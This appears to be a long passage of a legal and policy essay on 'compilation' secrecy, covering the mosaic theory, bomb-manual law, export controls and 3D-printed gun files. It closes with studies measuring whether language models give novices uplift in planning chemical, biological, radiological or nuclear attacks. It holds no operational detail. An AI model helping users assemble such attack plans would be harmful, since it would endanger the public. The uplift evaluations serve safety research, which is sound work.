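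An agency can also classify a compilation after someone requests it. Section 1.7(d) permits this for information not yet officially released, if the agency goes document by document and its head, deputy head or a designated senior official takes part. The reason can be innocent, since nobody at the State Department may notice the connection between the three records until a requester asks for all of them at once. But the rule also gives an agency a convenient way to withhold information it does not want to release.

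### Why the order does not reach private authors

Section 1.1(a)(2) of the order limits classification to information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. If a contractor compiles the fishing records at the State Department's request, the compilation is produced for the government, and an official can classify it. A journalist who lawfully obtains the same three records and writes that the talks are taking place has produced her own information. Holding a copy of her article does not give the Department control over it, because the order defines control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access.

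Marchetti, like Morland, was a private author, and the courts could restrain him only because of his agreement with the CIA. Executive Order 13526 would not have helped the government against Morland, but it leaves the requirements of the Atomic Energy Act in place. The born secret doctrine might therefore apply to a private person's compilation about nuclear weapons even though the order does not. Neither would cover the same person's compilation about submarines or spy satellites unless it also contained Restricted Data.

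The ownership rule also marks a difference in what a compilation can reveal, depending on who made it. In a 2017 case cited by the Department of Justice, a court let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial database of legal materials, even though any subscriber could read the same documents. The court accepted that releasing the government's set could reveal national security information that was "not evident from looking at the documents in isolation". The government's choice of printouts could reveal what its lawyers were working on, whereas a law student who happened to print the same documents would reveal only a private interest in the subject.

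When an agency releases its own records, readers also know that the records are authentic, which gives them some of the confirmation that a private compiler lacks. A judge can therefore accept that the CIA's legal bills could complete a foreign analyst's picture without accepting that a private compiler's guess could do so.

Obama's order also addresses a danger that *The Progressive*'s case had made obvious, that officials can confirm a secret by drawing attention to it. An agency may reclassify information it has properly released only if, among other conditions, it can recover the information "without bringing undue attention" to it, which is rarely possible once the information is on the internet.

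### Pozen's objection and the case for deference

David Pozen, then a law student, published the first detailed study of mosaic theory in the Yale Law Journal in 2005. He called the theory "essentially valid" but argued that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, conflicted with the Freedom of Information Act, and invited abuse. Agencies had asserted the theory more aggressively after 2001, and Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more closely, even though precedent was against closer review.

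Few people dispute the first part of his view. The presenter of WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts*, a radio interview with Pozen, supported the theory by arguing that American analysts work out what adversaries are planning from scraps of open information, so adversaries can do the same. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, likewise calls it uncontroversial as a statement about the world, but notes that people usually use it to argue for doing something.

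Judges have even accepted the mosaic theory when it was used against the government. In *United States v. Maynard* (2010), the D.C. Circuit held that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment by tracking a suspect's car by satellite for four weeks, although each trip was on public roads. The court quoted the line about "the uninformed" that Haynsworth had written in the CIA's favor, according to emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*. When the Supreme Court decided the case in 2012, Justices Samuel Alito and Sonia Sotomayor supported some version of the theory, according to Just Security.

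In a mosaic argument, the agency claims that the requested item would reveal a secret to a hostile reader who has certain other information. The agency often does not say what that other information is. This makes its claim nearly impossible to falsify, because for almost any item one can imagine other information that would make it dangerous. For example, the number of sandwiches sold in an army canteen could help a spy estimate how many generals visited, if the spy knew that each visiting general eats exactly two.

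To test the claim, a judge would need to know roughly what *K* contains, whether a real adversary is likely to have it, and how much *x* would add. *Sims* came close to providing this information for the universities. Section 1.7(e) should make the test easier still, because when an agency classifies a compilation, the official who says the pieces reveal something has all of them. The agency can show them to the judge in private, and the judge can look for the connection. Becker's question about the abstracts was a modest example of what Pozen asked for, since anyone with the bulletins could have counted the abstracts.

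The same facts can also support deference to the agency. An agency that described *K* in public would be telling its adversaries which pieces to collect. A judge who sees *K* in private still has to guess how a foreign analyst would use it, and the agency has more experience making such guesses. Becker's 12,334 entries also make about 76 million pairs, too many for officials to have examined every one. If a court demanded proof of the exact dangerous combination, the agency could not provide it until someone had found that combination.

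Congress supported both sides. In 1974 it overrode President Gerald Ford's veto to let judges decide for themselves whether an agency had classified a record properly. But the Senate report on the same amendments said judges should give "substantial weight" to the agency's sworn statements, and the courts have mostly followed the report. Some deference is reasonable, but the argument for it is strongest when the agency has explained how the pieces might fit together, because a judge who is told only that they might fit has to rely on the agency's reputation.

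It is hard to find out how often the theory is misused. One requester tried to by asking the FBI for its records about the mosaic theory, including any about its use in handling requests like his. The FBI said that some files it had first listed as relevant were irrelevant and that it had destroyed others. In *Shapiro v. Department of Justice* (2019), the D.C. Circuit overturned a ruling for the FBI because the FBI had not explained in its sworn statement how it knew that the files were irrelevant or destroyed. The court did not decide whether the theory was valid. The case shows that judges will insist on an explanation when the dispute is about whether a file exists or is relevant, which they can check more easily than a prediction about foreign spies.

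### Unclassified records and AI tools

Executive Order 13526 is still the governing order. The Information Security Oversight Office cited it as its authority throughout 2026, and the office's December 2026 list of notices contains no notice of a replacement. The list still shows a 2017 notice on classification by compilation as in force.

By 2026, agencies had software that could compare far more records than any official could read. In a notice of March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) told agencies using AI systems how to protect both classified information and "controlled unclassified information", which some law or policy still requires agencies to protect. Staff may not enter either kind into a system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment that does not meet the required security standards. ISOO also distinguishes between systems that learn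 from what users type and systems that keep it within a fixed boundary, and advises agencies to consult their security and technology officers before deciding what a system may hold.

These rules address leaks. They do not mention compilation, although, according to the notice, agencies are expected to use AI to "manage and manipulate organizational information at scale". An employee could follow every rule, give a commercial chatbot 10,000 records that are neither classified nor controlled, and receive an answer that no single record contains. If the answer revealed the fishing talks, it would be the sort of association that section 1.7(e) covers, and it would already be on the chatbot company's computers.

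The order has a procedure for employees who create something that seems to need classification but lack the authority to classify it. They must protect the material and promptly send it to an agency with that authority, which has 30 days to decide. The procedure depends on employees knowing what they have written, so it works less well if an employee skims a long machine-written summary and misses the sentence that may need classification.

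Official concern about combining records is more explicit in the rules on publishing data. The Evidence Act, a 2018 statute on open government data, addresses the risk that a data set that is safe alone may threaten privacy or security when combined with other available information. In January 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance under that law on opening government data. In September 2026 ISOO cited the guidance and the government's AI policies as reasons for agencies to protect controlled unclassified information consistently.

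An agency has to do that review before it publishes. Once the records are public, anyone may have an AI system search them for connections, and under section 1.1(a)(2) the government cannot classify what the system finds unless the person is working for the government.

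## 1980 to 2022: private publication of assembled weapons information

Outside the nuclear field, neither the born secret doctrine nor the classification rules apply to private authors. Anyone who wanted to stop them from publishing compiled public facts about explosives, murder, communications cables, milk or guns therefore had to use a different law or persuade them.

### What the Justice Department concluded about bomb manuals

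In April 1995 a truck bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, and within hours somebody posted directions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute information about making explosives if the distributor "intends or knows" that somebody will use it for a crime. The Senate approved her proposal without dissent, but in 1996 House and Senate negotiators replaced the proposal with an order for a study.

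The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) carried out the study and found that public instructions were plentiful. A "cursory search" of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications substantially devoted to the subject, and a single website offered more than 110 texts. Some of the most useful material came from legitimate manuals for farmers, engineers and soldiers.

The Justice Department printed a number of titles and some excerpts, having decided that the material was already too easy to find for a list to make a difference to bombers. Two years earlier, the Department of Energy had made the opposite judgment about the Nth Country Experiment when it withheld a bibliography of unclassified publications. The Justice Department did withhold confirmation of the sources' accuracy, warning that naming a source did not mean vouching for it.

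The Department's evidence that manuals caused crimes was weaker. Investigators often found manuals in suspects' homes, and between 1985 and June 1996 they recovered literature from the internet in at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings. The number of bombing incidents had risen almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, but the Department admitted that it had no data linking the rise to published instructions. Nobody knew what the people who had the manuals would have done without them. To the Department's knowledge, no one had built a working nuclear device from published information. It knew of about 117 nuclear threats since 1970, and roughly half included sketches or phrases taken from public sources, which helped make the threats look credible.

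The Department concluded that the law did not allow Congress to ban such publications outright. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the Supreme Court protected a newspaper that printed a rape victim's name after finding it in a police report. The Court reasoned that punishing people for repeating truthful information already in the public domain serves little purpose. Congress would not ban encyclopedias and blasting manuals, so a ban on the more sinister books would leave the same facts available.

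In a 1997 note, the U.S. Department of Justice applied this principle to *The Progressive*. It read Judge Warren's opinions as allowing the restraint only because the critical information was not "in the public realm", and thought the government had seemed to concede the point by dropping the case. That is a fair reading of Finding 15, but it omits the compilation argument that the government's own lawyers had made in 1979. The Department assumed that a manual was no more dangerous than its sources and did not consider what the compiler had added.

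The Department reached a different conclusion about people who mean to help a criminal. An architecture professor may show students the plans of a bank, but someone who gives the same plans to bank robbers is an accomplice, "even if he obtained the blueprint from a textbook". The offence is helping the robbers, which a person can do with a public document.

Existing federal law covered the publication of weapons information unevenly. Aiding and abetting required that the crime take place and that the helper want it to succeed, while conspiracy required an agreement. Feinstein's wording would have covered cases that met neither test, but "knows" could be read to cover almost anyone who published on explosives, since every such author can foresee that some stranger will misuse the text. The Department therefore suggested two offences, one based on the speaker's purpose and one on the speaker's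 knowledge of a particular recipient's plans.

### 18 U.S.C. 842(p)

Senators tried to attach the proposal to two defence bills, and negotiators removed it both times. Congress finally enacted it in 1999, as section 842(p) of title 18. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) sets out the two offences, which both concern teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction:

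- Under (2)(A), the speaker must intend that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence. The audience can be the whole internet.
- Under (2)(B), the speaker must know that the person receiving the information intends to use it for such a crime. The speaker need not want the crime to happen.

The maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. Congress made the law narrower than the Department's draft, which would have covered any federal offence and many state ones.

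Section 842(p) has no exception for public information. An engineer can lawfully publish an entire manual on blasting rock, but a man who photocopies one page of it for a friend he knows is planning an attack can go to prison. A prosecutor does not have to prove that the page was secret, new or hard to find. The questions that troubled Warren in 1979, about how much skill the author needed and whether the parts had ever appeared together, have no bearing on guilt, although they might help a jury decide what the author was trying to do.

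The law depends on evidence of the speaker's intent. In 2003 Sherman Austin, a 20-year-old anarchist in California, pleaded guilty under the intent provision over an explosives guide on his website and received a year in prison. A university computer scientist reposted the same guide as a free speech protest and was not charged. Both outcomes are what Congress intended if Austin wanted readers to use the guide and the scientist did not, but the main public difference between the two men was their politics. The U.S. Department of Justice had already written that a publisher's advocacy of crime, though itself protected speech, could serve as evidence of intent, which makes publishing the same text riskier for someone with radical views.

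### *Rice v. Paladin*

A lawsuit over murder instructions tested the same idea while Congress was debating the statute. James Perry bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, by mail order from Paladin Press, and in 1993 he killed three people in Maryland for pay. The victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the murders.

To seek an early ruling that the First Amendment barred the suit, Paladin accepted, for that purpose, that Perry had followed the book's instructions and that Paladin "intended and had knowledge" that criminals would use the book to plan murders for hire. It also listed readers with innocent purposes, including novelists, police officers and criminologists. In 1996 the district judge ruled for Paladin, accepting its explanation that "intended" meant only that it knew some readers would misuse the book, as Stephen King might know about his novels.

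The Justice Department's report criticized that decision, and in November 1997 the Fourth Circuit reversed it. Judge J. Michael Luttig, who drew heavily on the report, held that the First Amendment does not protect a publisher who means to help people commit murder. Paladin had relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected advocacy of crime unless the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Luttig answered that *Brandenburg* concerns urging people to commit crimes, whereas detailed instructions help them do it. He thought a jury could find the necessary intent from Paladin's concession, its marketing and the book, which addressed the reader as an apprentice killer. He did not expect the ruling to endanger journalists, because plaintiffs could rarely show that a news organization wanted its readers to commit crimes.

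According to Paladin's owner, Peder Lund, *Hit Man* began as a crime novel by a Florida housewife. If so, she had no professional secrets to reveal and presumably relied on public sources and her imagination. That would have been a serious argument for Paladin under the tests Warren used in 1979, but it did not matter to the court, which was concerned with the publisher's intent.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In May 1999, shortly before trial, Paladin's insurer settled for several million dollars and Paladin stopped selling the book, so no jury decided what Paladin had intended. The ruling is a weaker precedent than its forceful language suggests, because it relied on Paladin's concession that it intended to help murderers, and few other publishers will concede that.

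### Volokh's objection to intent

"Crime-Facilitating Speech", a 2005 *Stanford Law Review* article by Eugene Volokh, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the fullest case against relying on intent. Volokh used the term for any speech that, intentionally or not, makes it easier to commit a crime or get away with it. This includes bomb manuals, but also chemistry textbooks, reports of security flaws and detective novels. Nearly all such speech is also useful to honest readers.

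Volokh argued that it is too hard to distinguish speakers who want a crime to happen from those who merely know that one is likely. Jurors have to infer intent from a speaker's tone or politics, so careful authors with unpopular opinions may decide not to publish. Malicious authors can hide their intent with a preface about public education. The harm is also the same whatever the author intended, because readers can still follow the instructions.

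Volokh would have allowed the government to punish such speech in three situations. The first, which closely resembles section 842(p)(2)(B), is when a speaker gives information to a few people, knowing they are likely to use it criminally. The second is when the speech has almost no lawful use, such as a list of stolen passwords. The third is when the speech could contribute to extraordinarily serious harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. Volokh treated the 1979 case as an example of the third.

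This last exception keeps the sensible part of Warren's "disparity of risk", the idea that greater harm justifies more caution, but limits it to a few subjects. Somebody still has to judge whether a text compiled from public sources adds enough to the danger to be worth suppressing, and Warren's two opinions offer little guidance on that.

Volokh's criticism is strongest against section 842(p)(2)(A), which can apply to a text addressed to everyone. It is weaker against (2)(B), where a prosecutor usually needs evidence that the recipient revealed a plan. The U.S. Department of Justice similarly noted in 1997 that a rule about particular recipients leaves an author free to publish to everybody else.

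### Gorman's maps and the milk paper

In the two best-known disputes of the 2000s over research based on open sources, the authors clearly meant no harm, so laws that depend on intent did not apply to them. The argument was about whether they should choose to publish.

Sean Gorman was a doctoral student at George Mason University. For his dissertation he used public material, much of it from the internet, to map American businesses and industries and the fibre-optic cables that connected them. He then used mathematics to find the most important links. In July 2003 Laura Blumenfeld reported in the *Washington Post* that the work had alarmed officials and executives who had seen it. Richard Clarke, who had recently left his post as White House cybersecurity adviser, said that Gorman should hand in the dissertation, get his grade and then burn it. Gorman told the paper that he was worried about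 his degree, while the officials were worried about national security.

Clarke was concerned that maps which were harmless enough individually could, once selected and connected, save an attacker months of work and show which of thousands of cables were worth targeting. Gorman argued that the network's owners needed the same information to find and fix its weaknesses. A telephone company knows where its own cables run but may not know that a competitor's cables follow the same route.

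The university moved the data to a locked room, and Gorman agreed to publish only general findings. He got his degree, published a book on infrastructure protection in 2005, and founded a mapping company that received money from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. The compromise was reasonable, since the people who could repair the network could still see the details, and it worked because Gorman and his university accepted it. If he had posted everything online, officials would have had difficulty classifying a student's maps of other people's cables.

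The second dispute ended in full publication. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University built a mathematical model of a deliberate contamination of the American milk supply to estimate how many people it could harm and which precautions would help most. They argued that the government should make its voluntary security guidelines compulsory. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted their paper. On May 27, 2005, just before it was due to appear, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, called the paper a "road map for terrorists" and asked the Academy not to publish it.

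The Academy delayed the paper, met with officials in June, and published it on June 28. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, wrote in an accompanying editorial that the information a terrorist might want from the paper was already easy to find on the internet. He thought the analysis would be more useful to people protecting the food supply. The Department still disagreed, and a spokesman said the Department would have to deal with the consequences if the Academy was wrong.

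Alberts's argument that the paper's inputs were public does not settle whether its results were safe. Wein and Liu selected published figures and inferred estimates from them that none of the sources contained. Alberts argued more persuasively that the results mainly helped defenders, because they ranked precautions, and regulators and dairies were the ones who could adopt them. Simonson could answer that an attacker would learn from the same ranking which precautions were missing.

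Neither side went to court, and it is hard to see what law the Department could have used. The paper was not about nuclear weapons, its authors had no criminal purpose, and the government did not control their work. In February 2003, a group that included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings* had accepted some responsibility for such decisions, saying that a journal should sometimes change or reject a paper whose potential harm outweighs its benefit. The Academy applied this standard in 2005 and decided to publish.

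### Public data under export control

The government can also use export controls against private authors. The *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* require a licence to export "technical data" about items on a list of military equipment. Showing the data to a foreigner counts as an export, and the State Department has taken the view that posting it on the open internet does too.

Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, these regulations exempt information in the public domain, defined as information that is published and generally accessible, for example in bookshops and libraries. A compiler who uses only such sources seems to be safe, but the exemption does not cover an author's own conclusions until the author publishes them. In 2015 the State Department proposed a rule that would have required official approval before anyone put technical data into the public domain. The rule would have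 amounted to a licensing system for writers on military technology, and the department did not adopt it.

According to a U.S. Department of Justice summary, the Ninth Circuit said in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) that the government could not use export control to restrict the general exchange of scientific information. It could restrict only exporters who knew or had reason to know that the recipient would use the information to make or operate weapons.

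The public domain exemption did not cover encryption software. Under 1996 rules, anyone could export a printed book containing encryption code, but needed a licence to send the same code abroad on a disk or over the internet. Officials were concerned that a computer could run the electronic version almost at once, while someone would first have to type in or scan the printed one.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged these controls. He had described an encryption method in a paper and in source code, the form of a program that people write and can read. He complained that the rules stopped him from teaching his method or presenting it at conferences. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. The majority relied on evidence that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other and check each other's work. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that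 a computer runs and few people can read. The dissenting judge considered encryption code a tool, regardless of how academics also used it.

The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. The government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on AI regulation, adds that even as guidance the opinion concerned only software used directly in academic research. Two other appeals courts soon agreed that code can be speech, though both thought the government has more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses.

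### Defense Distributed and printable guns

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes computer files for making guns and gun parts with a 3D printer. In 2013 it posted files for a single-shot plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in a few days before the State Department told the company to take them down because posting them might have violated export rules.

The company sued in 2015. In 2016 a divided Fifth Circuit refused to let it publish while the case continued, although copies of the files were already on other websites. Much like Warren, the majority reasoned that wrongly stopping the company would cause temporary harm, while wrongly allowing publication would leave the files online permanently. That argument is weaker when the files are already circulating, since an order against one company does not remove copies held by others. In 2018 the government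 settled and agreed to allow publication, but several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the government from doing so.

In 2020 the federal government moved most civilian firearms from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's, which also generally exempt published information. However, Commerce's rules cover published gun files on the internet if they are "ready for insertion" into a machine that can produce a gun or its frame, although they don't cover a published book of drawings of the same gun.

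In November 2018, New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state, except a registered or licensed manufacturer, digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. The law requires no criminal purpose and has no exception for files that are already public. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, argued that it violated the First Amendment.

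The Third Circuit rejected their challenge in February 2026. Writing for a unanimous panel in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive use or purpose. Judges must consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. She compared code to navigation charts, which convey information but which courts have treated as products because pilots rely on them as they would on a compass. She also rejected a well-known comparison between code and sheet music, because a score does nothing until a musician plays it.

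The panel did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had alleged that its files were "mere information stores" that produce nothing automatically, and that all of them had technical, artistic and political value. Krause found this too vague because the complaint did not explain what the various files contained or how a printer used them. New Jersey had not restricted some of the files it mentioned, which were texts about gun laws. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add detail.

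Both sides described the result selectively. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the dismissal largely to "legal technicalities", which plays down a new constitutional test that other courts may adopt. Everytown, a gun control group, had filed a brief supporting New Jersey. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) welcomed the decision, but its title claims too much, since a better complaint might still succeed.

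The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). On August 10, 2026, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression. They say the appeals courts now disagree on this question. New Jersey's response was due on September 11, according to Josh C, in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*.

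### Subject matter, intent and function

American law thus has three main grounds for acting against a private person who publishes assembled weapons information, and each treats public facts differently.

| Legal ground | Main examples | Effect of the facts being public | What the government has to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject matter | Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act | None in the Act's definition; a possible defence under the First Amendment | That the text contains nuclear weapons data, plus the harm or state of mind needed for an order or a penalty |
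| Intent or knowledge | Section 842(p); *Rice v. Paladin* | Almost none | That the speaker wanted to help a crime, or knew the recipient planned one |
| Functional code | New Jersey's 2018 law; the Commerce Department's 2020 rule | Almost none once a machine can use the file | That a machine can make the weapon from the file |

The subject-matter approach is the only one under which the government has argued in court that a compilation can be dangerous in itself. It is also the least legally certain, because it can apply to an author who writes for the general public with no bad purpose, and the First Amendment protects that kind of speech most strongly. An approach based on intent is more legally secure, but prosecutors often learn of a speaker's intent only after the speaker has helped somebody, and the most dangerous compiler may be a careless one with good motives.

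Function is a different test because a printable gun file adds something besides selection, connection, inference and confirmation. A reader of Morland's article would still have had to understand it, check it and turn it into a design, whereas someone with a gun file and a suitable printer can skip most of that work. This is a better reason to regulate the file than the claim that its measurements are secret, but it does not apply to an article in ordinary English, however good its instructions are.

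None of the three therefore covers an author who writes such an article in good faith, from public sources, about anything other than nuclear weapons. Wein and Liu were in that position in 2005, and the government could only write to their publisher.

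## 2023 to 2026: does AI synthesis of public sources give uplift?

In July 2023 the compilation argument returned, this time about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned a Senate subcommittee about their risks. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) states that some steps in using biology to do harm need knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether models could supply those steps, and found that they could supply some, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if progress continued, models would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years. He warned that, without safeguards, many more people could then attempt a large biological attack.

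A piece that is missing from Google and textbooks sounds more like the unpublished "core" that Judge Warren found in Morland's article than like the government's 1979 argument about assembling public facts. But a language model learns mostly from text that people have already written, so it must have either met the piece in an obscure source or inferred it from common ones. Warren's Finding 15 had the same ambiguity. Amodei gave the senators only a coarse summary and offered the details in private, so outsiders could not tell which kind of missing piece Anthropic meant.

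Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a group of Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists, stated the compilation claim more directly in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They worry that a model may reduce the time, skill and judgment a non-expert needs to "transform dispersed information into a coherent plan of action". On this view, a model can be dangerous even if every fact it provides is public.

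### Marginal risk

The usual reply is that a model adds no danger by repeating what people can already look up. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument into a method for judging open models, which anyone can download and run. They argued for assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing technology such as web search. Under their method, an analyst identifies the threat, assesses the existing risk and defences, and only then asks what the model changes.

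They applied this method to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this showed a lack of evidence for added risk, not that the studies were wrong. In a footnote, they suggested that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, in which case even an AI that compiled public sources very well would change little.

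Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of a model that provides biological information available on Wikipedia, which they said merely duplicates an existing risk. That is true of a single fact, but much less clear when a model picks ten relevant facts out of ten thousand pages and explains how they fit together, even though all ten are on Wikipedia. Their definition can still be applied to this case because it compares what people can do with the model and without it, so both sides can accept it as a test. The Justice Department lacked such a test in 1997, when it could not say what the owners of bomb manuals would have done without them.

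### A novice in place of a nation

In 1979 the concern was that another government would use Morland's article, and Ray Kidder's best argument was that any government able to use it could find the secret without it. This argument does not work for a novice, who may not know which journals exist. The claim that AI synthesis gives uplift is therefore stronger than the government's 1979 claim on the question of whether the reader would have found the information anyway.

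The Progressive case is a weaker guide to what readers can do with the information. Warren accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement. A medium-sized nation has factories, but a novice with a perfect plan still has to obtain materials and carry out delicate work. The main dispute now is whether biology is like the hydrogen bomb in this respect or more like cooking.

A model can select and connect information much as Morland did, and it can sometimes make inferences. Morland's article could not answer questions from a reader who misunderstood a paragraph or whose first attempt failed, whereas a user can tell a chatbot what went wrong and ask what to try next. Warren feared that the article would be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", and a system that troubleshoots could repeatedly help users get past mistakes that no author had foreseen. A chatbot is also harder to censor.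 The government could mark a fifth of Morland's manuscript for deletion, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it.

The comparison favours the model least when it comes to confirming that information is correct. The government vouched for Morland's account by suing, but a chatbot states its errors in much the same tone as its correct answers. A user can put the same question to several chatbots, but their agreement is weak evidence if they learned from the same mistaken source.

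### Studies that scored written plans

The earliest controlled studies found little evidence of uplift. The RAND Corporation had 15 small teams plan a biological attack, randomly assigning each to use either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI ran a similar test of GPT-4 with 100 biologists and students as participants, and the small gains were not statistically significant. Kapoor and colleagues cited both results in support of their footnote. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. RAND's 15 teams were also too few to reveal anything but a very large effect.

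Anthropic reported a larger effect in May 2025. It asked people with little relevant training to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and compared those who had its models with those who had only the internet. Those with Claude Opus 4, then its strongest model, scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards. The company said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of danger those safeguards were designed for, though it did not say that the model definitely had.

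A ratio of 2.53 is hard to interpret without the underlying scores. It could describe a rise from 10 to 25 points out of 100 or from 35 to 89, and only a score of 89 would be close to a complete plan. Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that even the best plan in an earlier trial contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. The groups were also very small. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, note that earlier uplift trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants, so one unusually able person could noticeably change a group's average.

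A plan score measures selection, connection and inference together. The grader can see that a plan is better but usually cannot tell whether the model found a better source or worked something out. The score does not measure confirmation, because the grader knows whether the plan is right even if its author does not.

Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, was much larger and could separate these additions a little. It recruited 527 people with at most modest training, divided them among the four kinds of weapon, and asked each to write a plan based on a fictional attacker's circumstances. One group had only a search engine, another had an unreleased Amazon model from the start, and a third planned with the search engine on one day and revised the plan with the model the next. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

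People who start from nothing need help with selection and connection, while a person revising a finished plan mainly needs someone to find its mistakes, which is closer to confirmation. The effects on these two groups did not always go together, and in at least one domain they went in opposite directions, which is a reason to doubt any single figure for how much a model helps.

Gupta and colleagues counted an effect as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. Compared with a search engine, the model met this standard only in the radiological domain. Yet in every domain the experts rated some of the model's help as equal to a specialist's instruction, from 19 percent of the plans in biology to 69 percent in chemistry, so its output alone would have caused alarm in all four. Kapoor and colleagues had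 asked researchers to distinguish between what a model can provide and what it adds to a search engine.

The study could easily have missed a moderate effect in the other three domains, because it had only about 45 people in each group and applied a statistical correction for testing many measures at once. Its nuclear scenario concerned obtaining and smuggling material, not designing a weapon, so it has no bearing on the kind of secret at issue in 1979. Amazon was also testing its own product. It says it then added safeguards and repeated the tests, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

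Trials with trained biologists have produced some of the stronger results. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. The graders judged no plan fully workable. The ratio, about 1.7, is lower than the one for novices using Opus 4, but the biologists already knew much more at the start. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. These users resemble the second-tier countries that worried Hans Bethe in 1979, which were competent enough to use an idea but perhaps not to find it.

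### Virology questions and other computer tasks

Early in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, with questions from each expert's own specialty. The questions are about troubleshooting practical laboratory work, so they come closest to testing for Amodei's missing pieces. But the test measured the model alone, and METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, pointed out that it remained unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do.

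Zhang and colleagues gave this test and seven other sets of biology problems to novices. Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with and without models. Another 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most of them did one long task, either with or without models. Participants working without models could search the internet with AI features turned off. Everyone had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

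With models, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, making them about three and a half times as accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with models divided by the odds without them. The gain is still large, and the study's margin of error for the odds ratio, from 2.63 to 6.87, excludes 1, the value that would mean the models made no difference.

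On the virology test, novices scored 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with models. Experts with the internet but no models scored 22.2 percent, more than four times as high as novices with the same access. Kidder and Bethe had disagreed about how much a reader can extract from open literature, and on this test novices without models extracted very little. A question counted as correct only if the person judged all of its 4 to 10 statements correctly. Random guessing would succeed at most about once in 16 tries, so the unaided novices' score may be no better than luck.

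The comparison with experts is less reliable because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The experts also outscored the assisted novices on a molecular biology test, 32.5 percent to 25.3 percent.

For one long virology design problem, the researchers gave every novice the published paper on which the problem was based. Novices without models scored 58 percent and those with models scored 53 percent, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. If so, the models helped on other tasks mainly by selecting relevant material, which the researchers had already done here. This evidence is not strong, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, some models refused to help, and the models had not received the paper.

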